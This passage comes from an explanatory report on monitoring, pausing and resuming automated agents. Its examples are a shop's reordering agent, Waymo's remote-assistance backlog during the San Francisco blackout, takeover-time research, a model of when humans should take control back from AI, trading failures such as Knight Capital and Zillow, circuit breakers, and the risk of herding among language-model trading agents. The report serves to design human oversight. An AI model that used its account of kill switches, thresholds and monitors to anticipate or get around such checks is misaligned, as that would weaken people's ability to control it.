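| Stock at most 60 units | $750 | $960 | $960 |
| Stock last week's sales plus 20 | $720 | $1,520 | $2,720 |
| Let the buyer order | $660 | $1,460 | $3,060 |

Ordering nothing is the worst choice in all three cases, worse even than following bad forecasts. It makes sense only if one more order could do great damage, as with the truckload bought just before a safety recall. The 60-unit limit works best if demand has fallen but loses many sales if it hasn't.

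The simple rule does well partly because demand in this example never varies. If demand varied from week to week as it usually does, last week's sales would be a noisier forecast than a long-run average, and the shelf would run empty in about 12% of weeks instead of 5%.

Dai and colleagues suggest two standard inventory rules as fallbacks. A base-stock rule restores stock to a fixed level, and an (s,S) rule orders up to level S whenever stock falls below s. But these levels also come from past sales. A base-stock level of 120 would produce the same orders as the failed agent, so the shop has to choose levels that suit the new conditions.

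### When stopping does harm

A driverless car that stops can block other traffic, whereas an exchange can pause a whole market at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its service was new. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delays contributed to congestion.

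In a later filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon, that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and that it suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though not all of these were at dark signals. After over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself.

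City records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) show problems before 5 p.m. and after the suspension. Firefighters who reached the failed substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic, though the records don't show why it had stopped. Another stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Between 3 and 8 p.m., emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city counted 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m. because suspending the service didn't clear the cars already on the street.

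The accounts differ on some details. The city documented at least four cases in which first responders moved stalled cars, while Waymo knew of two. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure matches the 1,593 stops, which involved only 829 cars. KQED also reports that Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, which fits the filing, since 62 is 3.9% of 1,593.

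Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Each car did what it was designed to do when unsure, but the company had too little capacity to answer all of them.

A safe stop also has to last until help arrives. During the Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several Waymo cars needed towing after their batteries died in heavy traffic, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

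### More requests than people can answer

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They answer requests but don't watch the cars continuously. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of seven companies told Senator Edward Markey how often their assistants intervene, so outsiders can't calculate how close Waymo's assistants normally are to capacity.

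A smaller example with made-up numbers shows how a fleet can exceed its limit. Suppose 200 cars share 20 assistants, and each request takes a minute to answer. Normally, a car drives for 20 minutes between requests, so the assistants get about 9.5 requests a minute and are busy about half the time. If the cars need help independently of each other, more than 20 need it at once less than 0.1% of the time.

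A power cut now makes each car request help after every 5 minutes of driving. At first the fleet produces almost 40 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 20, so the queue grows. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue levels off when only 100 cars are moving, because they produce 100 / 5 = 20 requests a minute. The other 100 are standing still, with 20 getting help and 80 waiting for about four minutes each. Before the power cut, only about 5% of the fleet was standing still at any time.

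The assistants can keep up with 20 × (5 + 1) = 120 cars, because each car makes one request every six minutes, counting the minute of help. The company could therefore take 80 cars off the road or increase the assistants to 34. It could also halve the number of requests, which would reduce the load to about 18 a minute. Short waits would still occur by chance.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. After the rival opens, the shop's buyer could similarly halve the orders for all 80 staples at once instead of reviewing them one by one.

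Giving everyone the same answer also spreads any mistake in it. All seven companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants, but Senator Markey's office (2026) cites a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car that casts doubt on this claim.

The order in which assistants answer cars also matters. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others during the power cut. Permission to proceed doesn't help a car stuck behind another one, so assistants may need to free the cars in a particular order. Because order matters, emergency services also need a separate line. According to KQED, a California law requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

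### How quickly people can take over

The best measurements of people's readiness to take back control come from cars that drive themselves until they need the driver. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in driving simulators. The studies measured the time from an alert or a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows which factors changed the take-over time when other conditions stayed the same. The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert come from five or fewer studies.

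| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 seconds |

Drivers who take a long time to take over may have been able to do it faster. The 19.79-second average, for example, came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown.

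Drivers can react quickly without understanding the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles and finds that researchers often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over. One of the studies it cites found that drivers still had low awareness of the situation with that much time. The slowest drivers may also need much longer than the average. In another study, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of them needed more than 7 seconds just to start steering or braking.

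Liang and colleagues recommend predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In ten studies that recommended a time limit, the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. That buffer may be too short, because eight of the ten recommended at least the longest time they had tested. But warning drivers much too early can also worsen the outcome, partly because they may mistake the warning for a false alarm.

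The buyer has hours rather than seconds to respond, but she too can act before she understands the situation. She could place a sensible order within minutes and overlook four oversized deliveries already on their way. She may also be out of practice. Li and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation", which is that automation gives operators less practice but leaves them the hardest cases. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover, which suggests that rehearsal helps. To stay in practice, the buyer could order a few randomly chosen products herself each month.

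Regular checks also mean that the shop doesn't depend entirely on the agent to call for help. Li and colleagues give a formula for spacing them. If each step is right with probability p, and the chance that all steps between two checks are right must be at least τ, the largest number of steps is

ln(τ)/ln(p), rounded down

With p = 95% and τ = 50%, this is 13 steps. If a regime change reduces p to 70%, the chance of 13 correct steps in a row is only 1%. A schedule based on the agent's old accuracy therefore makes checks too infrequent when the shop most needs them.

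### When most alarms are false

A buyer who gets many false alarms may stop responding. Suppose coverage has fallen to 50% for ten of the retailer's 10,000 products. The rule of four misses in ten weeks gives about 8 real alarms alongside the 130 false ones calculated earlier, so only 6% of alarms are real. At $15 of the buyer's time per check, checking alarms pays only if catching a real change saves more than about $250.

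If she ignores half of the alarms, her chance of catching a given change falls from 83% to about 42%. Requiring five misses instead of four gives about 16 false alarms and 6 real ones, so 28% are real. If she checks them all, she catches 62% of the changes, so the less sensitive rule works better in this case.

The takeover experiments don't show how quickly attention fades as false alerts accumulate. Zhang and colleagues recorded 18 features of each experiment, but not the share of earlier alerts that were false, so their average takeover time of 2.72 seconds may not apply to a driver who has had months of false alerts. The shop can measure this by recording how many alarms the buyer opens and how long she takes to respond.

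### A model of when to switch

*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models a project that switches between two modes. In one, a person directs the work with help from an AI and decides how much effort to put into checking it. In the other, the AI works alone with a small automatic safeguard.

The model assumes that errors come in clusters. For example, a coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may mislead it again. The error rate at any moment is

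base rate + a boost from each past error, which fades with time

Suppose the base rate is 0.1 errors a week, and each error adds a boost of 0.3 that halves every two weeks. Right after an error, the rate is 0.4. If no more errors follow, it falls to 0.25 after two weeks and 0.175 after four. In the simulations, checking with effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies the boosts by 1 − e. An effort of 0.5 would cut the 0.4 to 0.25, and full effort would still leave the base rate of 0.1. The penalty for checking grows with the square of the effort, so doubling the effort quadruples the penalty.

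The controller weighs the project's quality against operating costs, checking, instability and a penalty for each handoff. It sets one rate for taking control from the AI and another for giving it back, rather than switching at a fixed threshold. With a return rate of 0.5 per hour, the AI waits two hours on average to regain control, and the chance of a return within the first hour is 39%. In an example run, the takeover rate rose after errors, and the return rate rose during quiet periods under human control. Because the timing is random, the model isn't suitable for emergency stops, which Yan and colleagues leave out.

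They trained a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulation. Starting with the AI in control, it scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in control throughout. Starting with the person, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing over. Higher scores are better. The best split depended heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in the simulation, starting with the AI in control | Share of time under human control |
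|---|---|
| Errors trigger half as many further errors | 0.9% |
| Baseline | 46.4% |
| Errors trigger 1.5 times as many | 73.6% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% lower | 76.0% |
| Fixed cost of human control 25% higher | 13.7% |

A shop that misjudges the cost of its buyer's time by 25% could therefore get very different advice. Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. In logs of coding agents, a model that used the history of errors predicted later errors better than one that didn't, but the test sessions contained only 52 errors. The effect of checking is an assumption.

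The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of errors promptly, but a shop that waits four weeks for outcomes doesn't. In the model, a quiet period is also evidence that risk is fading. But after a regime change the base rate may have risen, and a quiet month with the buyer in charge may only show that she orders well.

### Letting the agent resume

Waymo resumed its service the day after the power cut, except in areas that were still without power. Resuming in this way is reasonable when people know what caused the trouble and can see that it has ended. The shop's agent could likewise resume once roadworks that had kept customers away were finished. If a rival has opened for good, the agent has to show that it can forecast the new demand before it resumes.

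The agent can show that its forecasts work again by continuing to forecast while the buyer places the orders. The shop then runs the earlier betting test in reverse. The bettor starts with $1 and bets that the miss rate is back at 10%, at odds that would be fair if it were 30%. Each hit multiplies her money by 0.9/0.7, about 1.29, and each miss by 0.1/0.3, about 0.33. The shop can let the agent resume when she reaches $20, because she has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there if the agent still misses 30% of the time or more.

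A fully recovered agent needs at least 12 forecasts to pass the test, and about 26 on average. Nine outcomes are enough to give a finite 90% interval but too few to pass, since even nine hits in a row bring the bettor only to $9.60. Some mediocre agents also pass, because the bettor's money tends to grow whenever the miss rate is below about 19%. If the shop wants to rule out a miss rate of 15%, a fully recovered agent needs about 275 forecasts.

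An agent should have to meet a stricter standard to resume control than to keep it. Engineers call this gap between thresholds hysteresis. Suppose the agent stops after four misses in ten weeks and may resume once the count is down to three. An agent that misses 30% of the time meets that condition in 65% of ten-week periods, so it would repeatedly stop and resume. If resuming requires at most one miss, that agent qualifies in only 15% of periods, compared with 74% for one that misses 10% of the time.

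The handoff fee in Yan and colleagues' model also discourages switching, but when they raised it, the simulated project tended to stay in whichever mode it started in. The shop should therefore base any such fee on the work a handoff actually takes, such as the time spent briefing the buyer.

Returning authority to the agent in stages limits the damage if the test was wrong. Suppose a wrong order costs $100, and the agent gets 30% of orders wrong instead of 10%. Giving it all 100 products at once would cost an extra $2,000 a week, while giving it five would cost an extra $100. Five products ordered weekly produce 30 outcomes in six weeks, though fewer of these are independent if the products share promotions. The outcomes show how accurate the forecasts are when the agent's own orders affect sales. If each outcome takes four weeks to come in, this first stage takes ten weeks.

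## Trading halts and firms that stopped too late

For decades, financial firms have let programs place trades, and some of these programs have lost huge sums before anyone stopped them. Regulators' orders and company filings show when the warnings came in several of these cases and why nobody acted on them in time.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US stocks. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing program received 212 small customer orders and made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, puts the loss at more than $460 million. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

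The trouble began when a technician installed a software update on seven of the eight routing servers but missed the last one. On that server, the setting meant to turn on a new feature started an old feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old feature was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. But Knight had moved the function that counted those shares in 2005 without retesting the rest of the old feature, so the server kept sending orders.

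The failure didn't involve a forecast, so a calibration monitor would not have caught it. Knight could have caught it with a simpler test that compared the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it, and the SEC criticized the firm for having no such control.

Between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old feature, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

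By the end, Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both stocks bought and stocks sold short. If these had built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. At that pace, a firm-wide limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

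Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started the old feature on those servers too. The common remedy of reverting to an earlier version is safe only if that version still works. Disconnecting the router first would have given the technicians time to check.

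Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in a case closer to a failed forecast. After a weekend test, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to generate price quotes on Monday morning. Knight limited that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a check to a list. But it didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders for other reasons, and it had no way to test whether those systems were using outdated data.

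### Quantitative funds, August 2007

Knight's failure came from one firm's software, but in the week of August 6, 2007, many funds lost money together because they held similar investments. The funds used models to choose which stocks to buy and which to bet against. The two sides were supposed to balance, so that a rise or fall in the whole market would hardly affect the funds.

In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2007) had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it bought the previous day's losing stocks and bet against the winners, expecting prices to partly reverse. With $8 of positions for every $1 of capital, it lost 4.6% on Tuesday, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday, then gained 23.7% on Friday.

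The table shows the result of stopping on different days, based on these simulated returns. Each result is the sum of the daily returns from Monday onward, assuming the fund can sell everything at no cost.

| When the fund stops | Return for the week |
|---|---|
| After Tuesday | −2.6% |
| After Wednesday | −14.0% |
| After Thursday | −25.4% |
| Never | −1.7% |

A fund that stopped on Tuesday did almost as well as one that never stopped, while one that waited until Thursday took all the losses and missed the recovery. But funds could hold on only if their lenders allowed it, and doing so was a gamble because nobody knew on Thursday evening what would happen on Friday.

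Khandani and Lo suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet demands from lenders after losses on mortgages. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Those funds then cut their own positions to limit their risk. This was sensible for each fund, but because many did it at once, it moved prices further and made the losses worse. If the first sale costs every fund 1%, and each later round of sales costs them 80% as much as the round before, the total loss approaches 5%.

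These losses can happen without a bad forecast. Khandani and Lo imagine several funds that buy all stocks with odd identification numbers and bet against those with even ones. If one large fund has to sell in a hurry, the others lose money too, even though a stock's identification number has nothing to do with its returns.

The funds' risk forecasts did fail. Measured by its 2006 volatility, the simulated strategy's three-day loss was 7.6 standard deviations, which should practically never happen if returns follow a normal distribution. Past data gave little warning of such a week, since the strategy had barely been affected even in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered huge losses. Any monitor that tested these forecasts would have raised an alarm, but the funds couldn't have known from it whether the change would last.

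The strategy's average daily return, before trading costs and borrowing, had also fallen over the years, from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.13% in 2007. A fund that held $2 of positions per $1 of capital in 1998 would have needed about $9 per $1 in 2007 to earn the same return. By borrowing more each year, a fund could have reported steady returns while its forecasts were losing value, but it would have entered the bad week with much larger positions relative to its capital.

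Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative because the evidence is indirect. In a later paper, *What happened to the quants in August 2007?* (2011), they found signs that the trouble began in July and continued until the end of the year. They also dated one burst of selling to the morning of August 1, nearly a week before the worst losses. Friday's rebound was therefore a poor sign that conditions were back to normal.

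### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, a US property website, started buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell them. To decide what to pay, it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead. On an earnings call in November 2021, Zillow (2021) said it had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. Instead, it earned 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth.

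Zillow's second-quarter profit already reflected a forecasting error nearly three times as large as the target allowed. Home prices had risen faster than its models predicted, so the error increased profit. The reordering agent's profit also rose when demand doubled, despite the bad forecast. A monitor that counted errors in both directions could have raised an alarm while the business still looked successful.

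Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). The value of its inventory, mostly homes, rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September, according to Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* (2021). Because sales were so far behind purchases, Zillow did not yet have sale prices to check its forecasts against for most of these homes.

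In its results for that quarter, Zillow (2021) reduced the value of its homes by $304 million, or about 7.5%, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It had stopped making new offers in October, and on November 2 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. But it had already signed contracts for more homes, so it expected its inventory to keep growing until the end of the year and to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on those homes. The shop's agent would face a smaller version of this problem with four weeks of orders on their way.

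The forecasts that Zillow blamed may not have been the only cause. Investors sued the company, and court rulings that Zillow (2026) submitted to the US Supreme Court summarize their allegations. The investors say managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors. On a $400,000 home, 7% would be $28,000, compared with a target of staying within $8,000 of breaking even. They also allege that Zillow paid its contractors less and that many then turned down work, which left homes waiting for renovation. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

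If the allegations are right, comparing the algorithm's price forecasts with later sale prices could have shown that the forecasts were good even while the company overpaid. Zillow would have needed to record the algorithm's original offer, the managers' increase and the final sale price separately. A shop whose managers adjust the agent's orders needs the same kinds of records to tell a bad forecast from a bad adjustment.

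After the closure, Zillow (2022) reported that it was selling its homes faster and on better terms than it had projected, so its forecasts during the closure had been too pessimistic. It also reported that the homes division still lost $881 million before tax in 2021. The better sales don't show that closing was a mistake, because forecast errors in either direction make it risky to buy thousands of homes with borrowed money.

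### Which cases were forecast failures

The cases differ in what failed and in how much a monitor of the forecasts could have helped.

| Case | Main failure | What scoring the forecasts would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Faulty software repeated orders | Nothing, because the router made no forecasts |
| Quantitative funds | Forecasts of risk missed the effect of funds selling together | A sudden failure, but not whether it would last |
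| Zillow Offers | Price forecasts were wrong in both directions, and managers allegedly raised offers | Large errors, but only months after each purchase |

Knight needed a limit that would stop orders automatically. The funds needed to know how many others held the same stocks, which they couldn't learn from their own forecasting errors. Zillow is most like the reordering agent, because it kept committing money on forecasts whose outcomes arrived late. Buying fewer homes until enough of the earlier ones had sold would have limited its excess loss, even without a faster way to detect the errors.

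### Limits on orders, positions and losses

Regulators require trading firms to have controls that can stop a program without diagnosing what is wrong. In the United States, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. They must also block orders whose price or size looks wrong, or that appear to be duplicates. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year.

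The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had listed the firm's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The EU's equivalent is RTS 6, a technical standard that has applied to firms using trading algorithms since 2018. It requires limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and a kill function that can immediately cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the triggering event. Firms must also limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When an algorithm reaches that limit, the system shuts it off until a designated employee turns it back on. Such a limit could have stopped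 Knight's router without anyone having to read an e-mail. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates supervision of EU markets, published a further briefing on algorithmic trading in February 2026.

These limits apply to orders, positions and losses, so they can miss a forecasting failure that keeps all three within bounds. Suppose the shop blocks any order above 150 units and stops the agent if it loses money in a week. When the rival opens and demand halves, the agent orders less because it has more stock left over, and its profit falls but stays positive. Neither limit stops it, although every forecast is wrong by 50 units.

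A forecast monitor, by contrast, can miss a software fault. If a fault sends the same order 1,000 times, the forecast behind it may be perfect, so the monitor would not detect a problem. Even if the forecast was bad, the outcome would arrive too late to stop the orders. A limit on total orders would block the duplicates before they reached the supplier. The shop therefore needs both the monitor and the limit, and should connect the limit directly to the program that places the orders.

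A kill switch also leaves the firm with whatever it has already bought. Canceling Knight's unfilled orders wouldn't have removed its existing positions, and Zillow still owned thousands of homes after it stopped buying. Selling everything at once may cause further losses, as it did for the funds in 2007. For the shop, stopping new orders and clearing existing stock should be separate decisions, because a pause can be automatic but clearance prices need some thought.

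### Pausing a whole market

One firm's kill switch can't stop other firms from trading, so exchanges also have halts that apply to everyone. A famous early example came during the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. According to a joint report that September by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price.

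Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few investors wanted to keep what it was selling. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken the investor more than five hours. In the terms used here, this was a concept shift, because high volume was no longer a sign of plenty of buyers.

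The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. The pause stopped sales and gave buyers a moment to place orders. But this is a single case, and the price might have recovered without the pause.

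The pause also covered only the futures. Many individual stocks kept falling after the futures had started to recover, and some briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their pre-crash levels.

In response, US regulators introduced price limits for individual stocks, called limit up-limit down bands. For most large stocks, the bands are 5% above and below the average price over the last five minutes, with wider bands near the close. If that average is $50, the stock can trade only between $47.50 and $52.50. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

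Because the bands move with recent prices, they catch sudden jumps but can miss a steady decline. A stock that fell by 1% a minute would stay about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so in principle it could lose 45% in an hour without reaching the lower limit. The agent's next-day forecasts have the same weakness.

Separate market-wide breakers compare the S&P 500 with its previous close, so they can also catch a slow fall during the day. A 7% drop pauses all US stock trading for 15 minutes, a 13% drop pauses it again, and a 20% drop ends trading for the day. The two pauses don't apply late in the afternoon.

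The 7% breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. The table shows how far the index fell by the close each day.

| Date | Fall by the close |
|---|---|
| March 9 | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9.5% |
| March 16 | 12.0% |
| March 18 | 5.2% |

On the first three days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the pause, but it never reached the 13% threshold. A working group of exchanges and other firms concluded in 2021 that the breakers had worked as intended. That conclusion is reasonable, since trading resumed each time without a collapse. But we can't tell from the closing prices alone whether the pauses helped, because nobody knows how far the index would have fallen without them.

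Pausing many stocks separately can also cause trouble. On August 24, 2015, the bands triggered nearly 1,300 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Most of these products are funds that hold a collection of other assets. With trading in some of those assets paused, traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth, and some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

### Selling before the halt

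A halt can also encourage the selling it is meant to stop. Investors who expect to be unable to sell during a halt may try to sell before it starts, which pushes the price closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large stocks moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if the move reached 7%. On January 4, the breaker's first day, the index fell 5%, and after the pause it took about seven minutes for the loss to reach 7%. On January 7, the loss went from 5% to 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

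The two thresholds of China's circuit breaker were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first pause had good reason to hurry. In the United States, the second threshold is 6 percentage points below the first, which leaves more time to trade. Chinese stocks were also under pressure from a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so some of the selling would probably have happened without the breaker.

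Hui Chen and three co-authors explain how the effect can arise without panic in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, the more optimistic investors borrow to buy more stock. Suppose one of them has $100, borrows another $100 and buys $200 of stock. A 50% fall would wipe out her own money. Normally, she can sell some of the stock as the price falls, but she can't during a halt, so she has to reduce her borrowing before the halt begins.

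As the price nears the threshold, the optimists sell to more pessimistic investors, who will buy only at a lower price. The model predicts that a breaker makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely as the threshold approaches. The breaker can still narrow the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, because it cuts off the largest falls. Researchers who measure only that gap could therefore conclude that the breaker calms the market, even if it makes prices more volatile.

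The March 2020 halts are a weak test of the magnet effect. Three of the four came within the first six minutes of trading, and the one on March 16 came about a second after the open, so traders had little time to rush to sell before the halt. The Chinese episodes fit the theory better, but there were only two, and other news was affecting prices. The evidence supports leaving a wide gap between thresholds more clearly than it supports abolishing halts.

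### Trading agents that behave alike

Language-model agents could make it more common for many traders to act at the same time. If agents respond to the same events in similar ways, they could make prices more volatile when markets are already under stress. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, discussed this risk in *Agents of change*, a speech on June 30, 2026. She said that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026).

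The funds in August 2007 had similar holdings partly because they applied similar methods to the same historical data. Trading agents built on the same few language models could end up with similar holdings for the same reason. Using different models may not prevent this. In coding tests by Kaddour and colleagues, which didn't involve markets, models from different companies made the same mistakes.

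The Bank of England is studying the question with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Their Project Logos puts agents based on language models into a simulated financial market to find out which design features could lead to herding, where many traders make the same move at once. Breeden called the work an experiment and gave no results. A simulation lets researchers change one feature at a time, such as the model or its instructions, which they can't do in a real crash. But it may miss the effects of human traders, lenders and borrowed money, which all mattered in 2007.

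Breeden also suggested using such simulations to test safeguards. One is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another is adding public policy goals to the agents' objectives. She considers it unrealistic for a person to approve everything an agent does. Knight's router made an average of about 1,500 trades a second, so people could only have set its limits in advance or shut it down.

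A market-wide switch for AI agents could create its own magnet effect. If agents can predict when it will trigger, those trading with borrowed money have a reason to sell before it does, and they could sell much faster than people. Simulations of the switch should therefore also include the period before it triggers, when agents can detect that the threshold is approaching.

### What carries over to a single agent

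Knight's example shows that the shop needs a limit that blocks orders automatically, an alarm that reaches someone who will recognize it as one, and permission for that person to disconnect the agent before finding the cause. The shop can test all three by sending a deliberately excessive order through a copy of the system. A list of controls, like the one Knight's compliance staff drew up, wouldn't show whether the system would block that order.

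Zillow's experience also applies to the shop because Zillow's problem came from slow outcomes and purchases it had already agreed to make. The shop should count orders on their way as part of the agent's exposure. If it wants to risk at most 300 units and 250 are already on their way, the agent may order only 50 more, however confident it is. If unsold stock also counts toward the limit, the limit tightens automatically when goods arrive faster than customers buy them.

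A short market pause works because it gives other traders time to act. During the five seconds in 2010, they could decide to buy, and their orders helped the price recover. Pausing the shop's agent for five seconds, or even a day, gives it no new information unless new sales come in or the buyer investigates. Market halts also end after a fixed time, whereas an agent whose forecasts have failed should resume only after passing a test like the one described earlier.

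Stopping is also more dangerous when many others stop at the same time. One shop that stops ordering umbrellas hardly affects the supplier. If 1,000 shops use the same agent and the same alarm, they may all cancel their orders at once, and the supplier may cut production just before the rain returns. Their clearance sales could also push down one another's prices, much as the funds' sales did. The agents' operator could reduce this risk by cutting orders in stages and by checking a sample of shops before applying the alarm to all of them. Every shop would still need hard limits, because a fault that repeats orders can do damage before anyone has checked the sample.

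The magnet effect can also appear on a small scale. If store managers know that the agent's orders will freeze once unsold stock reaches a certain level, they may ask for extra deliveries as stock approaches that level, which brings the freeze sooner. The shop can avoid this by letting managers order urgent items through the buyer during a freeze, so they have less reason to rush.
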